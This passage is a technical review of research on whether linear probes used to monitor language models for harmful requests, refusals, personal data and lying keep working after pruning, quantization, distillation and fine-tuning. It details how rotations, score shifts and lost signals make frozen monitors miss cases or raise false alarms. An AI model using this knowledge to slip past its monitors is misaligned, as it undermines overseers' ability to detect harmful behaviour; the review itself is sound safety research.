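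Suppose Wanda must cut one of two weights. The first is 0.9 and its input has a norm of 0.1, so it scores 0.09. The second is 0.2 and its input has a norm of 1.0, so it scores 0.20. Wanda cuts the first, although it is more than four times as large, whereas magnitude pruning would cut the second.

Dividing every norm by the square root of the number of tokens leaves the ranking unchanged. A norm of 0.1 could then come from an input that equals 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and a norm of 1.0 from an input that always equals 1. The large weight adds 0.9 to the output on a few tokens, while the small one adds 0.2 on every token. If the first input responds to harmful requests, Wanda has kept a constant and removed a contribution that distinguishes those requests from others.

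If the calibration data contain enough harmful prompts to raise the first norm to 0.6, the large weight scores 0.54 and stays. The break-even norm in this example is about 0.22, which requires the input to be active on about 5% of tokens. If the input equalled 1 on every token of harmful text, at least six of the 128 calibration sequences would have to be replaced with such text to reach that norm.

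Real signals are more robust than this example suggests, since they usually depend on many weights. Wanda also removes the same share of weights from every output, so at 50% sparsity it can't cut off an output entirely, but it doesn't adjust the remaining weights to compensate. A signal can also survive pruning but change direction. When Chhabra and Khalili calibrated Wanda on harmful prompts that a model had refused, the pruned models resisted attacks at least as well as those calibrated on general instructions, but their refusal directions moved further.

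### Why matching outputs leaves the activations free

One freedom that output-only training leaves a student is to rotate its residual stream without changing its outputs at all. *SliceGPT* (2024) calls this symmetry "computational invariance", and some quantization methods, such as *QuaRot* (2024), exploit it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels before a block's non-linear step and returns when the block writes its result. The neurons inside the block therefore keep their old values, so a probe on them would still work after a rotation that defeats a probe on the residual stream.

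A student could match its teacher's output probabilities exactly and still stretch the activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem that if two models of equal width give identical probabilities, and their representations use every dimension, an invertible matrix A relates their last-layer activations. If the teacher's activation is A times the student's, a linear probe with weights Aᵀw on the student gives the same output as one with weights w on the teacher. A probe refitted to the student would therefore lose no accuracy, but the teacher's probe, left unchanged, could fail completely.

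Real students match their teachers only approximately, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their activations. Their proof rearranges clusters of activations. In a small version, a model places inputs of types A, B, C and D at the north, east, south and west points of a circle, and gives each correct answer a probability of 99.99%. A straight line separates A and B from C and D. Swapping the positions of B and C, along with their output weights, leaves the correct answers at 99.99%, and the KL divergence between the old and new models is only about 0.0005. But A and B are now on opposite sides of the circle, as are C and D, so no straight line separates the two pairs, and a linear probe for "A or B" would fail even after refitting.

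Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real images in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They trained a teacher to recognize 33 classes of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour, and then distilled students with a KL loss. The students classified the birds at least as accurately as the teacher, but linear classifiers on the students' activations identified the attributes only slightly more often than the chance rate of 3%. Students that matched the teacher's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, preserved the attributes much better.

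It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The bird models had only ten dimensions in the layer tested, and the distillation loss did not directly reward the student for representing the attributes. Sarkar and Deka also used a KL loss, but their language-model students kept all six broad concepts at a middle layer. It is mathematically possible for a student to lose a linearly readable concept, but that doesn't make it the expected outcome.

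### From GPT-2 to DistilGPT2

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, examined how a student rearranges a particular computation. The teacher was GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and the student was DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters). The task was to continue a number sequence hidden among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Haskins and Adams measured how much higher each model scored the correct next number than the last number given. They then disabled attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time by replacing their activations with averages from scrambled prompts.

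The table shows how much the preference fell when they disabled the main head for each job. Layers count from 0.

| Job of the attention head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | −28% (layer 1) | no counterpart found |
| Detect numbers | −33% (layer 4) | −88% (layer 2) |
| Move number information to the final token | −42% (layer 7) | −73% (layer 3) |
| Find the next number | −35% (layer 9) | −78% (layer 4) |

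The student lost one of the teacher's functions, performed the others in earlier layers and depended far more on single heads. It also merged the functions of two of the teacher's feed-forward blocks, in layers 9 and 10, into one block in layer 4. A monitor that read the teacher's repeated-item head would have no equivalent to read in the student. For the remaining functions, a monitor would have to read a different layer. Pruning the student further would also be riskier because fewer heads could act as backups.

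Haskins and Adams found that a small gap in task performance does not imply similar internals. They scored how similar each teacher and student were internally on a number-sequence task, with higher scores meaning more alike. BERT and its student DistilBERT differed less in task performance than the GPT-2 pair did (0.88 against 2.20), yet their similarity score was lower (0.89 against 0.95). The most similar pair, at 0.98, was Llama 3.1 8B and the depth-pruned model that Nvidia made from it. That student started from its teacher's weights, which may explain the similarity, although the pair was also much larger than the others. The study did not transfer a safety probe, and number sequences are very different from harmful requests.

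### What a rotation costs a frozen probe

The cost of a rotation is easy to calculate in an idealized case. Suppose the activations for harmless and harmful prompts form two round Gaussian clouds, each with a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and their means lie d′σ apart. A probe that points from one mean to the other has the full separation d′. If the line between the means then rotates by an angle θ, the distance between them along the probe's old direction shrinks to d′σ·cos θ. The spread along that direction is still σ, because the clouds are round. The frozen probe therefore has a separation of d′·cos θ, and

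AUC = Φ(d′·cos θ / √2)

An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. A 30° rotation reduces d′ to 2.09 × cos 30° ≈ 1.81, which lowers the AUC to about 0.90.

Recall falls much more, from about 41% to 30%, even if the operator resets the threshold after the rotation. With the 1% threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, as before, recall is Φ(d′·cos θ − 2.33).

| Rotation | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
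|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.93 | 41% |
| 15° | 0.92 | 38% |
| 30° | 0.90 | 30% |
| 45° | 0.85 | 20% |
| 60° | 0.77 | 10% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the distance between the means stays the same. If the modified model keeps the old difference between the means and adds a new one at right angles to it and 58% as long, the line between the means also rotates by 30°, but the frozen probe keeps its AUC of 0.93 because movement at right angles to its weights doesn't change its score. A refitted probe would do better than that. A probe can also get worse without any rotation. If the spread along its direction doubles while the means stay in place, its AUC falls to 0.77. Tsatsos, who derives the cosine rule, treats it only as a reference point, and found that probes on distilled models kept more separation than the measured angles predicted.

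### What a shift costs an old threshold

Compression can also add the same amount to every score. For instance, removing a weight whose input is nearly constant changes the output by about the same amount for every prompt.

If every score falls by half a standard deviation, the AUC stays at 0.93, but recall at the old threshold drops from 41% to about 23% (Φ(2.09 − 0.5 − 2.33)). If every score rises by the same amount, recall increases to about 60%, but the false-positive rate more than triples, to 3.4%.

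The two kinds of damage add up. A 30° rotation together with a downward shift of half a standard deviation leaves the AUC at 0.90 and cuts recall at the old threshold from 41% to about 15%. Resetting the threshold raises recall to 30%, but recovering the original 41% requires a new or corrected probe.

### Predictions that experiments can test

These arguments lead to different expectations about what should fail, and when:

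- If redundancy is the main problem, refitted probes should get worse as sparsity rises, and narrow features should weaken before broad ones. Adding harmful prompts to the calibration data should reduce the loss under Wanda. It can't make any difference to magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration data and so provides a control.
- If the reply is right, monitors for properties that the model acts on should survive better than monitors for properties it merely represents. In Duan's experiments refusal monitors were the most stable and privacy monitors the least. This is only weak support, because most of the losses came from fine-tuning rather than compression.
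- If compression mainly moves the signal, frozen probes should get worse while refitted ones do about as well as the originals. Where only the scores have shifted, resetting the threshold should be enough.
- Frozen probes should do far worse on students trained from random weights than on students that start from the teacher's weights, even where refitted probes work well on both.
- Quantization without a folded-in rotation should do less harm than heavy pruning, because it changes most weights slightly instead of removing many of them. The advantage should shrink at very low precision, where rounding sets many small weights to zero.

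## Experiments that carry an unchanged probe over to a modified model

The most direct way to test whether a monitor still works after its model is modified is to apply a frozen probe to the modified model's activations. Two studies from 2026 did this, though neither pruned a model, and their results seem to conflict. In June, Duan found that fine-tuning badly degraded the performance of many frozen probes, while quantization did almost no harm. In October, Tsatsos found that frozen probes worked about as well on distilled models as on the originals, even though DeepSeek had made those distilled models by heavy fine-tuning.

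### Twelve updates to two chat models

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, to detect four properties:

- Harmful requests, using labelled prompts from the public dataset WildGuardMix.
- Personal data, using matched texts with and without it.
- High-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts that describe low- and high-stakes versions of the same topics.
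- Requests that a model should refuse, using XSTest. This test set has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" The labels describe the prompt, not what the model does with it.

Duan then changed the models in twelve ways. Five were common quantization methods, two of which round activations as well as weights. Three were LoRA adapters, trained to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests, or to rewrite text without personal data. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter for safety, which runs on a 4-bit model.

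The probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different subsets of the data. The full grid of 2 models, 4 properties, 12 updates, 6 layers and 5 versions has 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them, because three of the quantization methods had no public Gemma checkpoint. In each cell, Duan compared the frozen probe's AUC on the same held-out prompts before and after the update, and counted the probe as unusable if its AUC after the update was below 0.70.

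| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant-style 8-bit (weights and activations) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
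| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast holds if Duan's cut-off for a large drop is set anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of the quantized cells had a large drop, compared with more than 35% for every kind of LoRA. Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the cause is the change to the weights and not the way the software applies it. QLoRA did the most damage although 4-bit quantization alone did very little, which also suggests that fine-tuning is the cause.

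All 2,520 cells in the grid come from two models, and the same few adapters recur across every property and layer. Duan's confidence intervals treat the cells as independent, so they are too narrow. The good result for quantization doesn't apply to methods that rotate the residual stream, such as QuaRot, because none of the five methods tested does so.

### Which monitors lost the most

The same updates affected the four monitors very differently. The medians below include the quantized models, which make up a third of the cells, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is larger than these medians.

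| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 7.9% | 0% |

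Part of this contrast comes from using the same cut-off, a 0.05 fall in AUC, for all four. If scores are normally distributed, a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its separation (d′) to fall that far, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. But the median losses in the table correspond to about 31% of d′ for personal data and 8% for refusal, so the personal-data probes were more fragile.

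At a 1% false-positive rate, the personal-data probes lost less recall than the high-stakes probes, probably because they caught few cases to begin with. These recall figures are rough because each monitor had at most about 150 negative test prompts, and a 1% false-positive rate then allows only one or two false alarms.

Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow property, which the model may encode in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the adapters also trained the model specifically on how to handle personal data. That training can't be the whole cause, because in a smaller follow-up the personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC under each of three updates, including ones aimed at safety.

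Duan refitted the probes in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests that drift caused the loss. Duan also ran two checks on whether the results depended on the experimental design. In the first, three separately trained safety adapters produced median changes in AUC within 0.024 of one another. In the second, which covered 12 cells, probes trained on the model's responses lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes trained on the prompts. Monitors that read a model's answers may therefore be at greater risk than the main results suggest.

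### Base-model probes on distilled models

Tsatsos started from four base models, which were trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. Each has two successors with the same architecture: a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model and a chat model from the original developer. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, each time holding out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts for testing, and chose the layer using only the training prompts. Tsatsos then applied each probe to the successors unchanged, keeping the means and standard deviations used to scale the base model's activations.

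A second test used OR-Bench, an external set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The table gives the change in the frozen probe's AUC from the base model to each successor.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation of the safety direction | Change on XSTest | Change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
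| Llama 3.1 8B | distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

These results rule out a collapse in probe performance but not a modest loss. On XSTest, the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model includes losses of up to 0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because the test rounds share most of their training data.

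Comparing the frozen probe's score on each successor with its score on the base model also understates the misfit, because the classes are slightly easier to separate in the successors. On the distilled Llama, the frozen probe scored 0.897, only 0.011 below its score on the base model, but a new probe trained on the distilled model scored 0.930, which is 0.033 higher than the frozen one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar improvement for truthfulness probes refitted on the later training stages of the OLMo-3 models.

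### Why a large rotation did little harm

To judge whether the safety direction's rotation of 30° to 35° was large, Tsatsos compared it with the rotations of 38 control directions unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, Tsatsos split the eight groups of prompts into two halves in every possible way and took the direction from one half's average to the other's. The other three separated prompts by length, by whether they began with "How", and by whether they contained a capitalized word after the first. Distillation rotated the control directions by similar amounts. The safety direction turned slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits in three of the four model families, and slightly less in the fourth. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every family.

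The angle was also a poor predictor of the damage. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% expected from rotation alone. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights. The evidence for a consistent gap comes from only four families.

Simulated changes can make safety classifiers look much less robust than real updates do. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues added artificial perturbations to the inputs of safety classifiers. A perturbation they equate with about 1° of drift cut the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, while the classifiers' average confidence fell by only 14%. Rotating the safety direction by 1° would barely change the AUC, so the perturbation must have disrupted the scores in some other way. Tests on real updates are a better guide to what a developer will face.

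### What the transferred probes respond to

A probe can keep its AUC because it still detects harmful intent or because it still responds to alarming words. To tell these apart, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best one, which counted short sequences of letters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the base-model probes. On OR-Bench, whose prompts came from an unfamiliar source, it reached 0.640. The probes' AUCs on OR-Bench ranged from 0.669 for Llama, barely better than the text classifier, to 0.840 for Qwen2.5 32B.

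At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, which fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that such probes rely heavily on wording. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts, so distillation made false alarms more common, though it hardly affected the ranking.

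Changing the test set hurt a threshold's performance even more. Using the base models, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. If a monitor misses more attacks after a release, the operator therefore needs to check whether the traffic has changed too.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

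In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (November 2026) examined thresholds more closely. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the original model, then froze both the probe and the threshold. They tested 16 public updates, such as a base model's conversion into a chat model or the next release of a chat model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total.

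The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes needed attention. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests. In the worst case, it rose from 1.0% to 15.1% when Mistral 7B was converted into a chat model. Recall also rose in all ten, so the operator would face more false alarms but would not miss more attacks.

The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the Mistral chat model had the opposite effect. Recall fell by half, from 74% to 37%, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so someone tracking only the AUC would have missed the drop.

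To test whether a non-linear probe would behave differently, Shire and Kim also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network in nine of the tests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of them, compared with eight for the linear probe. The extra complexity made little difference to the monitor's robustness, at least for this simple network.

### Earlier evidence from base and chat models

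Tsatsos reports that Shrivastava and Holtzman had already found in 2025 that probes trained on base models often worked on their chat versions. But Shire and Kim note that Das and Fioretto saw lower accuracy at most layers when they moved probes from Qwen2.5 7B to its chat version. On the same pair of models, Shire and Kim's own probe gained 0.004 in AUC, but its false-positive rate rose by about 60%. Shire and Kim used a layer chosen for its accuracy, which may explain some of the difference.

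Probes may transfer partly because chat training builds on distinctions the base model already makes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models refuse some harmful requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened the existing refusal mechanism. In the older LLaMA 1 7B, it added different mechanisms, so a frozen probe might do worse on that model.

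Some base models may also have been trained on chat-like text. In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a reader points out that the developers of Qwen2 included instruction data and text from an earlier Qwen model in its initial training. If the same is true of Qwen2.5, three of the four base models that Tsatsos used were closer to chat models than the term "base" implies.

An unchanged probe seems to work on another model only if the two models share ancestry. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth but were trained separately, and the probes performed at chance.

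### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

DeepSeek's distillation changed the models far more than a small adapter normally would, yet the frozen probes degraded less. The two studies differ in at least six ways that could have affected the results.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | two chat models | four base models |
| Training data for the update | general instructions, refusals or privacy rewriting | about 800,000 samples curated with R1 |
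| Property | four different ones | harmful requests only |
| Prompt format | chat template | plain text |
| Tokens read | the last one | average of the last eight |
| Layers | six fixed layers | the best layer on training data |

The two studies largely agree where they used the same prompts. Duan's XSTest probes had a median change in AUC of −0.005, and even if all their large drops came from fine-tuning, only 12% of the fine-tuned cells would have one. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from three monitors that Tsatsos did not test.

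The choice of property can't fully explain which probes remain stable, however, because XSTest and WildGuardMix have each produced both stable and unstable probes. Bakker and Louizos also trained XSTest probes on Qwen2.5 models and then fine-tuned the models on a few hundred refusal examples. Shire and Kim report that the ordinary frozen probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 AUC points across layers under LoRA. But Shire and Kim's own probes for WildGuardMix, the source of Duan's harmful requests, hardly lost any AUC.

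The content of the training data may affect a probe more than the amount of training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with adapters of the same size on different data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. Further training on the safety data reduced the error. Duan's harmful-request probes likewise lost the most performance under updates aimed at safety and little under the privacy adapter.

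The training data is the most promising explanation, because reasoning samples are less likely than refusal data to change how a model handles harmful requests. This is still partly a guess, since Shire and Kim trained only one adapter for each dataset and the damage was mainly to the threshold. Across all their adapters, the median loss in AUC was 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's LoRA updates, and they could not explain the difference.

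Tsatsos repeated the transfer at every layer, using the safety direction itself as a simple classifier, and the worst loss in AUC was 0.030, so choosing a favourable layer does not alone explain the good results. Layer choice can matter for other updates. Shire and Kim saw losses of up to 0.106 away from their chosen layers, and a fixed set of layers like Duan's may include some of these weaker layers.

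**Token position and prompt format.** The last token of a chat-formatted prompt usually belongs to the template and comes just before the model's reply. Fine-tuning that changes the replies might alter the activations at this position more than those at the user's words, but this is a guess and the evidence for it is weak. When Shire and Kim read the last position instead of averaging over the user's message, one update that had slightly raised the AUC now lowered it by 0.048. But they also changed the layer and the probe's training settings, and the update itself introduced a chat template. Tsatsos tested neither a chat template nor a different number of tokens.

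**Base or chat model.** Starting from a chat model is not enough to cause the damage. Eight of Shire and Kim's updates began with models that already had some chat training, and none changed the AUC by more than 0.005. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous 2026 study of the OLMo-3 and Apertus models, in which updates to such models affected a fixed threshold less than updates to base models did. If this difference matters at all, it should have reduced the damage in Duan's experiment.

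A decisive experiment would run Duan's four monitors on the R1-Distill models and vary the token position and prompt format one at a time, but nobody appears to have published one.

### What a frozen probe's score can't distinguish

In Duan's grid, 231 probes ended with an AUC below 0.70. Their scores alone don't show whether drift or erasure was the cause. The evidence for drift comes entirely from refitted probes and from Duan's later success in realigning activations. Because the 98% recovery is a median, a few cells may still have lost part of the signal.

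Good results are also ambiguous, because a frozen probe can score as well as before while missing signal that a new probe would find, as happened with the distilled Llama. It can also rank prompts correctly while its threshold is badly wrong. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests a harmful-request probe on models fine-tuned with few examples, using three thresholds: the original, one reset on harmless prompts, and the best one that can be chosen using the test labels. If resetting the threshold restores accuracy, the scores have only shifted, but if even the best threshold gives poor accuracy, the probe no longer separates harmful from harmless requests well.

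### Pruned language models

The only frozen-probe tests on pruned language models appear to be in *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026. As Shire and Kim describe it, a frozen probe flagged a smaller share of prompts at a fixed threshold after 2:4 pruning. The submission also found that a probe keeping its AUC on a compressed model did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests.

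Adjusting the probe's inputs for the compressed model's average activations, without changing the probe's weights, recovered most of the lost recall at the main layers tested. This suggests that pruning shifted the probe's scores more than it erased the information the probe reads. The result comes from only one study, and because that study used 2:4 pruning, it is weak evidence about higher sparsity or removed layers.

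*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives weak evidence that a probe can keep working after pruning. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original Gemma 3 1B failed to reconstruct 1.1% of the variance in that model's activations. After the pruning method Wanda had removed half the weights, the same autoencoder failed to reconstruct 2.4%, so it still captured most of the activation pattern. But a safety signal could account for less than 1% of the variance, so this result doesn't show that a probe would still detect it.

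The second experiment concerns a small network that detects intrusions into internet-connected devices. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports that pruning made the network's own output useless for several types of attack. New linear classifiers trained on its last hidden layer still detected each of those types with an AUC above 0.908. The original read-out had failed even though the hidden layer still contained the information, much as in Duan's fine-tuned models. Storing the final layer in 8 bits did no harm.

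### Compressed vision networks

No published test appears to have taken an activation-based anomaly detector built on a vision network and applied it unchanged to a compressed version of that network. Researchers have instead run detectors on networks that were already pruned. *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (2022) compared eight pruning methods and found that all but one generally preserved the AUC for recognizing unfamiliar images. *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning* (2023) also computed its anomaly scores from the pruned network, and *Average of Pruning* (2023) measured how detection changes as sparsity rises.

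These studies show that a developer can often get a working detector on a pruned network, but not whether the old detector, with its stored statistics and threshold, would still work. This question matters most for monitors that store the activation patterns of individual neurons.

Anyone who runs the missing test will need to measure false alarms before pruning as well as after, because a monitor can raise many of them on the original network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* reports that, before any pruning, a monitor requiring exact matches flagged about 33% of traffic-sign images, although the network misclassified only about 3% of the images.

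## Experiments that refit the read-out on the compressed model

Training a new probe on the compressed model shows whether the information the original probe relied on is now represented differently (drift) or has been lost (erasure), at least for that kind of probe at that layer and token position.

The full design produces three scores: the original probe on the original model, the frozen probe on the modified model, and the refitted probe on the modified model. They split the damage into two parts:

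loss from drift = refitted score − frozen score

loss from erasure = original score − refitted score

In the distilled Llama 3.1 8B that Tsatsos tested, drift lowered AUC by 0.033. The AUC loss from erasure was negative (−0.022), which means the signal had become slightly easier to read.

The main refitting experiments on pruned models don't test the frozen probe, so they can measure erasure but not drift. Some researchers re-estimate the safety direction instead of training a classifier, and measure the angle between the old and new directions. The angle shows how far the direction moved, but not how well the new one separates the two classes.

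### Truth probes on pruned models

A monitor for deception can use a truth probe, which predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. If the probe scores something the model asserts as false, the model may be lying. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, tested how well such probes work after pruning. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the pruned model one statement at a time and recorded the layer 12 residual stream at the statement's last token.

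The statements cover six topics, including the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the home countries of inventors. Each topic has affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and negated ones. For each test, the researchers trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning what true statements about cities look like.

They compared four kinds of probe:

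- Logistic regression is the standard linear probe.
- The mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, much as the safety direction runs from harmless to harmful prompts.
- Contrast-consistent search uses no truth labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction that scores them in a logically consistent way.
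- The truth-and-polarity probe finds one direction for truth and another for whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

The researchers repeated the experiment on two other chat models. The table gives each probe's average accuracy over the 12 sets of statements, where chance is 50%. It also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
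|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% → 77.8% | 94.2% → 87.2% | 92.9% → 84.6% |
| Mass mean | 90.2% → 74.9% | 87.6% → 79.9% | 90.5% → 83.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2% → 55.2% | 82.4% → 66.6% | 79.7% → 61.5% |
| Truth and polarity | 93.2% → 85.6% | 93.5% → 87.6% | 93.1% → 87.1% |
| Perplexity | 8.3 → 12.0 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 5.9 → 7.4 |

Every probe got worse on every model after pruning, even though each was retrained from scratch on the pruned model. If the logistic-regression probe makes errors equally often on true and false statements, and Llama 3.1 8B honestly affirms 1,000 true ones, the probe would wrongly label about 100 of them false before pruning and about 220 after.

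### How much of the loss is erasure

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the probe, so no single row of the table measures how much of the truth signal pruning erased. On the pruned Llama 3.1 8B, contrast-consistent search did little better than chance, but the other three probes reached 75% to 86% accuracy on the same activations. Most of the drop for contrast-consistent search must therefore come from the method. Because it doesn't use labels, it may fit some other difference between the paired statements once the truth signal weakens.

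Negated statements about cities show the same problem with supervised probes. After pruning, logistic regression's accuracy on them fell from 99% to 72%, but the mass-mean probe still classified 95% correctly at the same layer. The activations still separated true from false statements linearly, so the drop was not evidence of severe erasure. Logistic regression, trained on the other five topics, had not found the boundary. For affirmative statements about cities, logistic regression did better, with 90% accuracy against 76% for the mass-mean probe.

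A fairer estimate takes the best of the four probes for each set of statements, before and after pruning. For the five sets that Fu and colleagues report separately on Llama 3.1 8B, the best accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points:

| Statements | Best probe before pruning | Best probe after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 98.9% | 91.4% |
| Cities, negated | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Inventors | 84.4% | 74.2% |
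| Science facts | 90.3% | 83.7% |
| Science facts, negated | 79.9% | 74.3% |

Even this may overstate the erasure, because the test measures whether one direction still works across topics. After pruning, truth could still be perfectly readable but lie in slightly different directions for city statements and Spanish translations. A probe trained on both topics might then do well on both. The results are also accuracies rather than AUCs, and if the scores for a new topic all shift up or down, accuracy falls even if the probe still ranks true statements above false ones.

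The researchers chose layer 12 because it separated true and false statements best in the original model, but pruning could have moved the signal to another layer. They checked layers 5 to 15 of a model they had pruned with their own method, which prunes some layers less than others and improved average accuracy by 2 to 5 points over Wanda. Accuracy again peaked around layer 12, so a move to another layer in that range is unlikely to explain the loss.

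### Separability and sparsity

Fu and colleagues also measured the truth signal without training a probe. For each entry of the activation vector, they divided the variance between the true and false classes by the variance within them, and then averaged over all the entries in a layer:

separability = average over entries of (between-class variance / within-class variance)

Separability was highest in the original model and fell as sparsity rose. It changed little between 20% and 50% sparsity but was much lower at 65%. The best layers stayed between about 10 and 15 throughout.

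This measure is easy to compute but doesn't predict a probe's accuracy well, because a probe can combine many entries that each separate the classes only weakly. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the entries vary independently within each class. The squared separation available to a linear probe, d′², is then four times the sum of the individual ratios. With 4,096 entries and an average ratio of 0.001, d′ is √(4 × 4,096 × 0.001) ≈ 4.0, which gives an AUC of about 0.998. Real entries are correlated, so the true AUC would usually be lower.

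The probes themselves show a different pattern as sparsity rises. These are the logistic-regression results for statements about cities on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Weights removed | Perplexity | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 40% | 10.1 | 90.1% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 12.0 | 89.7% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 12.6 | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| 65% | 14.2 | 81.5% | 63.2% |

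Most of the accuracy loss had already occurred at 40% sparsity, the lowest level in this comparison, so it's unclear where the first drop occurs. Accuracy barely changed between 40% and 50%, then fell by another 8 to 9 points between 50% and 65%. A developer therefore can't assume that moderate pruning is safe for a monitor.

Probe accuracy on Llama 2 13B also fell at every step, but at first it fell more for affirmative statements. At 50% sparsity, accuracy was 84% for affirmative statements and 97% for negated ones, the reverse of the pattern in Llama 3.1. The statements a probe gets wrong after pruning may therefore depend as much on the model as on the topic.

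### A less capable model

The pruned Llama 3.1 8B had also become much less capable. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ fell from 82.5% to 60.5%. On WinoGrande, where a model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence, its accuracy fell from 66% to 56% (chance is 50%). A developer who ran these benchmarks would probably reject the model before relying on its monitor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pruning can damage a probe's signal, but not that this happens while a model's outputs remain good.

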